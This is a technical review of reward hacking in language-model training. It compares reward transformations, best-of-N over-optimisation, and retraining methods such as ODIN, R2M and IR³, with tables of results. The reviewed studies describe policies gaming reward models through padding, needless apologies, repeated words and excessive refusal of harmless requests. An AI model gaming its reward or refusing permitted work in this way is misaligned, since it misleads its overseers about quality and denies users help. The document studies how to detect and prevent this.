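
A bound on the reward also limits how far the best policy can move from the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward, which is at most B. Its KL distance is therefore at most B/β. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which with B = 1 allows a distance of 200. This limit is very loose, given that in the experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, a policy trained on the raw harmlessness reward was already advising people to see a professional too often at a distance of about 14.

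With such a small β, even the flat part of the curve can matter if training reaches the optimum. The sigmoid gives a response six points above the reference only 0.016 more than one four points above it, but dividing that difference by 0.005 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 22, compared with e^400 for the raw scores. The flat top greatly weakens the push towards extreme scores but doesn't remove it, so the benefits in practice probably also depend on how training behaves before it nears the optimum.

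### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues compared their method with the raw reward and seven alternatives. They trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, on about 33,000 examples from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model agreed with about 70% of the preferences in the test data. After one pass through the training data, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

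| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate against the starting model | Answer length relative to the starting model | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
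| Min-max scaled | 66.98% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.81% | 1.3 | 5.06 |
| Averaged reward models | 60.67% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| Separate length and quality heads, using only quality | 0% | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| Reward model trained with an added penalty on large values | 0% | 2.1 | 1.45 |

The win rates are near zero because the quality of the answers collapsed. When asked for an introductory slide on computer chips in aerospace, a policy trained on the raw reward wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Its reward score kept rising while its win rate fell.

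The table compares policies at the end of the epoch, so it overstates the gain for a developer who tests checkpoints during training and can stop before the collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that a good policy stays good for longer, so the stopping point matters less. In a second epoch, win rates declined for min-max scaling and averaged reward models but held steady for Preference as Reward.

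The log-sigmoid result may also understate how well that method works, because Fu and colleagues list a single β for the comparison. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried a range of β values and needed smaller ones for the log-sigmoid reward than for the raw reward to reach the same KL distance.

They also ran PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data with four base models. The raw reward eventually led to reward hacking in Gemma2-2B and complete collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Preference as Reward kept all three stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward, and Preference as Reward gave it no clear advantage.

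### Why min-max scaling helped and standardising did not

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. At any moment this is a positive affine transformation, which in theory is equivalent to changing β. If the scores have ranged over 20 points, min-max scaling divides every difference between scores by 20, so a β of 0.005 acts like 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw reward also reduced reward hacking.

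Standardising is also an affine transformation, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is usually much smaller than the range. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same β would act like a β of only 0.01. This probably explains much of the gap between the 67% and 0.03% win rates, although the experiment did not test it directly.

Min-max scaling also changes during training. When the policy finds a response with a record score, the range widens and the gaps between all the scaled scores shrink, as if β had gone up. A single outlier can therefore squeeze the ordinary scores together, which Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest is why min-max scaling gave inconsistent results in their experiments. The problem with clipping is that its upper limit, one standard deviation above the running mean, rises with the policy's scores, whereas a fixed cap on the raw reward did reduce reward hacking.

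The scale of the reward also affects the stability of training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a response will earn, and adjusts the policy based on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. The critic learns by minimising squared error, so multiplying all rewards by 20 multiplies its loss by 400. Settings that work at one scale can fail at another, and a critic that predicts poorly pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much steadier with Preference as Reward than with the raw reward.

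One paper supports bounding the reward with a proof that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)². At the paper's discount rate of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too high to be useful in practice. A simpler argument gives a much lower limit. The sigmoid reward arrives once, at the end of the response, and lies between 0 and 1, so its own variance can't exceed 0.25.

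### The smaller effect under GRPO

Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise and divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the raw reward and ended near 62% with Preference as Reward. The two rewards gave similar results for the Gemma models, and the raw reward finished slightly ahead for Qwen3-4B, at 84% against 81%.

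Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo the sigmoid's flat top. Suppose three responses score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the best and the worst from 2 to about 0.016, but it also shrinks the standard deviation. After the division, the best response gets 1.00, compared with 1.22 using raw scores, so training still pushes hard towards it. This effect is weaker when the group includes a poor response. With scores of −2, 4 and 6, the normalised gap between the best two is 0.59 with the raw reward and only 0.04 with the sigmoid. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as widely used, avoids the problem by leaving out the division.

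*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested Preference as Reward under GRPO as a baseline for its own method. On Anthropic's conversation data, Preference as Reward raised the average score, on a 0-to-1 scale, from 0.835 to 0.849 for one Qwen3 model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for a larger one. On mathematics, where each answer earned either 1 or 0, the average went from 39.8 to 39.3 for the smaller model and from 54.8 to 55.0 for the larger. When there are only two reward values, the sigmoid in Preference as Reward can only turn them into two others, and GRPO's normalisation then cancels the change, so the differences in mathematics are probably noise.

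In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame reward hacking in image generation on the way GRPO magnifies tiny score differences between similar images. They replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beat. With the same reward model, this reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark pictures and raised the score on their benchmark from 63.6 to 64.3. But their explanation is incomplete, because GRPO normalises the win rates too. Eight nearly identical images with slightly different scores still get evenly spaced win rates and an update of the usual size. Most of the improvement came from switching to a reward model that compares images directly, which raised the score to 69.5.

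GRPO's division also affects combined rewards. In an example from *GDPO* (2026), two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, or of 0 and 2. GRPO turns both pairs into −0.71 and 0.71, so a response gets no more encouragement for meeting two requirements than for meeting one. GDPO preserves the difference by normalising each reward separately before adding them. But separate normalisation could undo much of a log-sigmoid transformation, because if every response in a group is already harmless, it stretches the tiny remaining differences in harmlessness back to full size. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that when rewards are summed, positively correlated ones strengthen each other's influence on the total.

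### The highest-scoring response stays the same

With a single reward model, these strictly increasing scales don't change which response scores highest. In the first section's example, a padded long answer scores 3 and a better short one scores 2. Training on the raw scores made the policy write the long answer 88% of the time.

Preference as Reward, with references drawn equally from the two answers, gives the long answer a reward of 0.62 and the short one 0.38. The trained policy then writes the long answer 61% of the time, much less than 88% but still more than the reference policy's 50%. Subtracting the length bias brought that share down to 12%. Best-of-four sampling returns the long answer exactly as often as it did with the raw scores.

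## Why corrections fail at the top scores and as the policy changes

An error rate measured for a corrected reward score before optimisation can be far below the rate afterwards. If the correction still overrates one response in a hundred, best-of-N sampling picks an overrated response whenever it has the highest score, and training makes such responses more common. Temperature corrections in weather forecasting are more stable because the forecast does not affect the weather. A correction that goes wrong on one day in a hundred will probably keep going wrong about that often, as long as the model and the climate stay the same.

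Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this effect, called reward over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one fixed reward model as the true reward, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the trained models. Under best-of-N sampling, the true reward first rose with N and then fell, while the trained model's score kept rising.

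### How best-of-N concentrates on the top scores

Suppose we rank all the responses a policy might write to a prompt by their reward scores. A response's quantile u is the share of responses that score lower, so the top 1% have quantiles above 0.99. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the responses at quantile u.

A single draw is equally likely to land at any quantile. The best of N draws lies below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The derivative of u^N, which is Nu^(N−1), is therefore the probability density of the winner's quantile. Averaging the true reward over that density gives the value of best-of-N sampling:

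V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The formula uses only ranks, so a strictly increasing recalibration leaves V(N) unchanged. The formula also shows how quickly the top scores come to determine V(N) as N grows. Suppose a response's true reward equals its quantile, except in the top 1% of responses, where it is only 0.2.

| N | Share of selections from the top 1% | True reward without the fault | True reward with the fault |
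|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Best-of-N sampling works best at N = 11, and by N = 256 it does worse than picking at random. Yet the fault lowers the average true reward by less than 0.01, and the reward model still orders more than 98% of random pairs correctly. A check of average calibration would probably miss the fault too, because a random sample of 500 labelled responses would include only about five from the top 1%. If the developer labelled the winners of best-of-64 sampling instead, nearly half would be from the top 1%.

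Drawing one more response changes the result only if it beats the current best, which typically sits near quantile N/(N+1), so the value of the extra draw depends on whether Q is rising or falling near that quantile. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never falls if Q never falls, and that V(N) cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps.

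*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. The paper also states that V(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This holds when Q changes direction at most once, but not for every bounded reward. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the scores and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. V(N) then rises from 0.60 at N = 1 to 0.72 at N = 2, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000.

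### When a very high score stops being good evidence

Whether Q falls at the top scores depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In October 2026, Gui and colleagues worked this out for a simple model in which the score is a bounded true reward plus an error that is independent of that reward.

Suppose good responses have a true reward of 1 and bad ones 0. A score of 10 could then come from a good response with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely a good response is than a bad one to get a given score. It covers Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, Laplace errors with a scale of 1, and Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom. The Student-t distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common.

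| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 290 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With Gaussian errors, an extreme score is almost proof that a response is good, so V(N) keeps rising towards the highest possible true reward. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger once scores are high enough. If half of all responses are good, about 73% of the highest-scoring ones are good, and V(N) levels off there. With heavy-tailed errors, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 as the score rises, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. V(N) rises at first, then falls back to the average for a random response.

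A better reward model of the same type delays the decline and makes it milder but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with N up to 512 and found that V(N) declined for all the heaviest-tailed errors (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), however closely the scores tracked the true reward. With 30 degrees of freedom, V(N) was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. So a curve that rises throughout a test doesn't show that a larger N is safe.

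If a reward model's errors are largest for bad responses, best-of-N can pick worse responses than random selection, even when the errors are Gaussian, because the highest scores then come from bad responses. In one simulation where this happened, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Failures in real candidate pools

Gui and colleagues then looked for falling curves in real data. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, and scored the answers with a reward model from the Tulu 3 project. When the reward model was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and barely declined afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5 points more often than average when the reward model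 had both question and answer, but 3 points less often when it had only the answer.

The missing question was only part of the cause, and giving the reward model an unfamiliar format probably contributed too. When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual chat format, the best N was 96 and results did not decline significantly at larger N. With a second reward model, results kept improving up to N = 256 even without the question.

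For a broader test, they used public data with 32 responses to each prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. They measured tail calibration by comparing the average true reward of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the average for all responses. The top eighth did worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then fell 6 points by N = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start. By N = 32, it was about 17 points below its N = 1 level with Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, and about 8 points below with the much larger Nemotron-340B.

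Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found a similar weakness in an AI judge they tested on the same code problems. Programs the judge rated more than 90% likely to be correct passed only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for mathematics answers. They suggest that a model that reads code without running it cannot detect the unusual input that makes a program fail a hidden test.

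The finding that failures are rare applies only to modest values of N. A pool of 32 responses contains, on average, less than one response from the top 1%, so it could not reveal the fault in the made-up example above.

### How training moves the policy away from the correction

Best-of-N sampling picks from the responses of a fixed policy, whereas training changes which responses are typical. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 responses then scores about 2.3 above the reference average. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.25 scores 4 above it on average, and only about one in 30,000 of the reference policy's responses scores that high. A correction fitted to a few thousand of those responses would have no examples at the scores typical of the trained policy.

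*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

average true reward = average score + average of (true reward − score).

Both averages on the right are over the current policy's responses. A correction estimates the second average from earlier responses, but training changes both averages while optimizing only the first.

For example, suppose 1% of a policy's responses are needless apologies. The reward model scores these 5, although their true reward is 0, and correctly scores all other responses 3. The average overrating is 0.05 points, which a developer might reasonably ignore. With β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of an apology by e⁴, or about 55. Apologies then make up 36% of responses, and the average overrating is 1.8 points.

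In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the superficial patterns that policies exploit. They also argue that a fixed reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes.

Other patterns are harder to anticipate. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy trained on a reward model alone ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt. A developer who corrected the scores before training would have had no reason to look for that word. The paper's method searches for such patterns during training and penalises them, but some persist, so the list of penalties tends to grow.

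Drift does not always spoil a correction, though. Agnihotri and Kapoor had their judge estimate the probability that a mathematics answer was correct, and recalibrated its estimates with a two-parameter curve fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. They then froze the curve and used the recalibrated probabilities as rewards to train a small Qwen model for 100 steps. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could check all 25,600 responses that the policy generated during training.

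The calibration held up, with an average gap of 7.4 percentage points between the stated probabilities and the actual share of correct answers. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of reward hacking. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training on the correct answers themselves (76.9%). This is the best available evidence that a fitted correction can keep working as the policy changes. However, the run lasted only 100 steps, and a policy has fewer ways to make a wrong number pass as correct than to make a bad essay pass as good.

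Changing the problems did more damage. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original policy mostly got wrong, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The trained policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for training on the correct answers, though the difference was not statistically significant. They blame the judge's overconfidence, but that can't be the full explanation, because their training method subtracts the average reward for each problem. Overrating every answer to a problem by the same amount would therefore make no difference. The judge was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on these problems, and recalibration could not have fixed that.

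A correction can also fail on new material when no policy has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge that rated code quality. After Wahi tuned its instructions on 15 directories, it matched the human ratings exactly on 80% of them, but it matched the labels on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it again matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Most of those 39 labels came from another AI model, which may account for part of the gap. The tuning failed to generalise from a small sample, and drift would add to this problem.

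One response to drift is to keep refitting the correction, as weather services do with a sliding window. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trains a policy to propose improvements to other models, and a predictor scores each proposal by consulting records of past trials. Between stretches of training, the method tries some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adds the real results to the records. This updates the predictions without retraining the predictor, and it provides evidence about the kinds of proposals the policy now favors. But this requires measuring true reward repeatedly, which is expensive if people have to judge the responses.

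### Choosing N and softening the selection

A developer who has true rewards for a pool of responses can estimate V(N) and limit N to the value where it peaks. Gui and colleagues chose such a limit using half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, the limit raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on average across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six where the top scores were worse than average. Tail calibration predicted well where a limit would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did so about as well.

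Best-of-N may need no correction beyond a well-chosen N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that if a reward model orders most pairs of typical responses correctly, best-of-N with the right N achieves an essentially optimal win rate. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking. To prevent this, they propose a variant that penalises the selection rule for making responses more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, and prove that, with suitable settings, its performance does not decline as N grows.

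In its strictest form, with M = 20, such a rule would pick at random from the top 5% of responses. In the example with the faulty top 1%, this gives a true reward of 0.82, close to the peak of 0.83, however many responses the system draws. But the developer has to choose M instead of N, and M = 100 would select only from the faulty responses.

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is 0, each response is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. The probabilities depend on the gaps between scores, so even a strictly increasing recalibration can change them. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by converting the scores to quantiles first. Their procedure, HedgeTune, then uses a one-time sample of true rewards to find the best λ or N.

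One test of soft selection used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a reward that was accurate except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true reward. With the best λ, the average true reward was about 10% higher than with ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. However, the fault was artificial, and λ was chosen with full knowledge of it.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in best-of-N selection for simulated robots. A policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator with deliberate errors predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The best λ depended on the type of error.

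| Error in the scoring simulator | Tasks completed safely, ordinary best-of-75 | Tasks completed safely, soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Khattar and colleagues compared several values of λ on the same tasks, so the gain reported for the best one is probably slightly too high. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely, so even ordinary best-of-75 helped on average.

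A stricter rule discarded every action the scoring simulator predicted to be unsafe. With random errors in object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. The rule missed these actions because the simulator predicted they were safe.

### Penalising unusual responses

Another approach is pessimism, which lowers the score of responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use unfamiliarity as the warning sign. They train a small network on typical responses to reproduce the reward model's internal activations. The network does this badly for unusual responses, so its error measures how unusual a response is. The system then selects the response with the highest value of

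reward score − λ × prediction error.

This is an added-information correction, so it can rank a familiar response above an unfamiliar one that originally scored higher. The table shows the accuracy of a small Llama model's answers on three reasoning tests. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty network only on questions from the first test, GSM8K.

| Test | Reward score alone, best N | Reward score alone, N = 512 | Score minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
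|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At N = 512, the penalty improved accuracy on all three tests. But without any penalty, a well-chosen N would have achieved most of the gain on GSM8K and done better than the combined score on the other two tests. On those two, the best method at N = 512 was to pick the most typical response, ignoring the reward score. The reward model evidently ranked responses poorly there, so the results may not carry over to stronger reward models.

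The penalty network needs prompts and sampled responses, but no labels. Choosing λ is harder without labels. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the total weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. The method also penalises responses that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

### Fitting the selection rule to known true rewards

A small set of true rewards can also show how much to trust each of several scores. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine scores from several models in a weighted sum and choose the weights that give the highest true reward on 200 labelled questions.

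The first experiment used a model that answered questions about images and was right 63.4% of the time on its own. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could control. As the reward became less reliable, the fitted weights shifted towards the model's own probabilities, so accuracy levelled off near what the model achieved alone. When the reward favoured the right answer less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, its fitted weight became negative. A high score was then evidence that an answer was wrong, and the negative weight reversed the reward's ranking of the answers.

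The second experiment used four language models to score answers to GSM8K problems. When the strongest model wrote the answers, which left the least room for improvement, the fitted weights did no better than ordinary best-of-N (84.3% against 84.5%). When a weaker Gemma model wrote them, the fitted weights reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for a single answer and 59.4% for the best version of ordinary best-of-N. Most of the weight here went to the strongest model's score, so much of the improvement came from having a better model judge a weaker one's answers.

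Khattar and colleagues tried a similar method on their robots by fitting the relative weights of safety and progress. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, the fitted weights raised safe completion at N = 75 from 70% to 86% on one group of tasks near simulated human hands, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across all 57 tasks kept out of the fitting. When the arm responded too weakly, weights fitted specifically for that error led to fewer safe completions and more safety violations.

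## Retraining the reward model or the policy

A correction fitted to reward scores can use only the features that a developer thinks to measure, such as a response's length. Retraining lets the reward model learn other distinctions from the text, including when a long answer is justified. Retraining takes more data, more computing or both, and users notice no difference until the policy is retrained too.

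### New comparisons from the current policy

The most direct repair is to sample responses from the trained policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model on these comparisons and then continue training the policy. The policy now often produces the kinds of responses that the reward model overrates, so the new data include many examples of them. In the earlier example, needless apologies appeared in 1% of responses before training and 36% afterwards. Among 1,000 random pairs of responses, the number in which exactly one response had a needless apology would rise from about 20 to about 460.

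*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as costly and effective only if the ratings are good enough. If annotators like apologies too, another thousand comparisons will only strengthen the mistake. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, where a policy and its evaluator keep adapting to each other and often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

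### Separate outputs for quality and length

ODIN needs no new comparisons. It gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score q and a length score l, and trains their sum to predict people's choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(q₁ + l₁ − q₂ − l₂).

Two further terms in the training loss separate the two scores. One rewards a high correlation between l and the number of tokens and penalises any correlation, positive or negative, between q and the number of tokens. The other keeps the final-layer weights of the two outputs perpendicular, so that they use different features of the text. Chen and colleagues then discard l and train the policy on q alone. The extra output adds almost no compute to reward model training.

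The reward model's training data were about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. A rank correlation between score and response length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people preferred the longer response and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on the others.

Those last figures show that a good deal of length bias remained. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The longer response must have scored higher in about 78% of them under the ordinary reward model, and in about 73% under ODIN's quality score. This is probably because the training loss measures correlation across responses to many different prompts, separately for preferred and rejected responses, so it never directly penalises a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.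 The length regression had much the same problem when it pooled prompts.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two reinforcement-learning methods and had GPT-4 compare the results at matched lengths. Policies trained on ODIN's quality score did better than policies trained on the ordinary score at nearly all lengths. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred those from the ODIN policies. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token from the ordinary score helped too, but less. This favours retraining over adjusting the scores, though adjusting them with a fitted curve might have worked better than a fixed penalty.

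After one bias is removed, the policy can still exploit the others. Fu and colleagues compared nine methods and found that a reward model of this type did not prevent the policy from collapsing.

### Ensembles and averaged weights

A developer can also train several reward models, for instance with different random seeds, and average their scores. If each model's errors have variance s² and any two models' errors have correlation c, the error of the average of k models has variance

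s² × [c + (1 − c)/k].

Averaging the scores of five reward models cuts the error variance to a fifth if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.68 of its original value, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share, so if all five score long answers two points too high, their average is also two points too high.

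Some methods also lower a response's score when the models disagree about it, treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This cannot catch a shared error either, because five models that all overrate a padded answer by two points still agree. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such errors. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In the nine-method comparison, averaging reward models likewise kept the policy from collapsing in the first pass through the data, but the policy's win rate declined in the second.

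An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for scoring, because every model has to score every response. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single model, which takes no more computation to run than any one of them. The models need the same architecture and usually the same starting point. According to Chen and colleagues, Ramé and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 to make reward models more robust to unfamiliar responses. The developer still has to train all the models, and there is no reason to expect averaging to remove a bias they share.

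### Updating the reward model during training

Retraining a whole reward model after every policy update would take too much computing. R2M, a method from Huang, Xia and colleagues, updates only a small part of it. The policy produces internal activations as it writes a response, and R2M passes these to the reward model through a small added module. The score then depends on both the text and the policy's current internal state.

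After each policy update, the method

1. takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt;
2. treats the first as preferred and the second as rejected;
3. updates the added module and the reward model's final scoring layer to widen the gap between them.

The rest of the reward model stays frozen, and the retraining uses no new labels. Late in training, the responses to a prompt become so similar that their scores nearly coincide, so an extra term in the loss widens the gaps among all their scores.

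The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group. The first column of results is for Llama 3 8B, and the second is for a smaller model that summarised Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate in summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
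| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retrained once on existing preference pairs, then frozen | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated during training | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M module added but never trained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both conversation and summarization. Two other forms of retraining helped in conversation but made summaries worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. Huang, Xia and colleagues say the existing preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which consists of general chat prompts, so a mismatch with the summarization task may explain one of those failures.

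With Llama 3, the R2M reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs rose from 69.2% before the training run to 78.6% after it, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary frozen reward model. The gain is surprising because R2M learned from its own labels. Replacing the policy's activations with random noise removed the benefit, so the activations probably carry information about quality. But R2M has no outside check on its labels. If the reward model scores a padded answer 3 and a better, shorter answer 2, the update treats the padded answer as the winner and makes the mistake larger, unless the activations correct for it. A policy and its evaluator could come to share the same errors in this way.

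### What a repaired reward does to a trained policy

Repairing the reward model doesn't change a policy that has already learned from the faulty scores. In the first section's example, the policy keeps writing the padded long answer 88% of the time until the developer retrains it on the correct scores of 2 for the short answer and 1 for the long one.

How far further training helps depends on where it starts. If the developer goes back to the original reference policy and trains again with β = 0.5, the share of long answers ends at 12%. It may seem cheaper to continue from the faulty policy and use it as the new reference. But its odds for the long answer are already 7.4 to 1, and the correct reward multiplies them by e^(−2), which brings them to 1 to 1. The policy then writes the long answer half the time. In general, if both rounds reach their optimum with the same β, the final policy is

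π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^((old reward + new reward)/β).

The old reward's errors remain in the exponent because the KL penalty now discourages the policy from moving away from the behaviour they produced. Halving β in the second round would reduce the share to 12% in this example, but it would also weaken the protection against errors in the new reward.

### Inferring the reward behind a trained policy

A developer may have a policy that behaves badly and no access to the reward model that trained it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward from the policy's behaviour and then retrain the policy against the parts that look exploitative. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranged, it gives

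r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

A response that training has made more likely must have had a high reward. To estimate this reward from samples, the method mixes one response from the trained policy with four from the starting model and trains a new network to pick out the trained policy's response. The network's score is the reconstructed reward.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on Llama 2 7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the reconstructed scores won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, close to the 50% expected of identical policies.

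They then split the score into contributions from many features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a small number of active features. They need roughly 100 to 500 examples of known reward hacking to find the exploitative features. They flag a feature if it raises the score on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For length bias, this method picked out 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

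The reward is now the sum of a clean part and an exploitative part, and Beigi and colleagues tried four ways of using these parts. Three retrain the policy with reinforcement learning. The fourth samples several responses from the existing policy, keeps the one with the best clean score and a low exploitative score, and fine-tunes the policy to imitate it. The first two columns of results come from a test with a known true reward, and the other two from a test of excessive caution.

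| Training | True reward | Learned reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Clean part minus a multiple of the exploitative part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
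| Clean part, with a cap on the exploitative part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitating selected responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Subtracting the exploitative part of the reward worked better than ignoring it, as the formula for a second round of training would suggest. Beigi and colleagues measure the KL penalty from the faulty policy, so training on the clean part alone leaves the old exploitative part in the formula's exponent. Subtracting that part once, with the same β, cancels it. In the padded-answer example, ignoring it would leave the share of long answers at 50%, while subtracting it would lower the share to about 2%.

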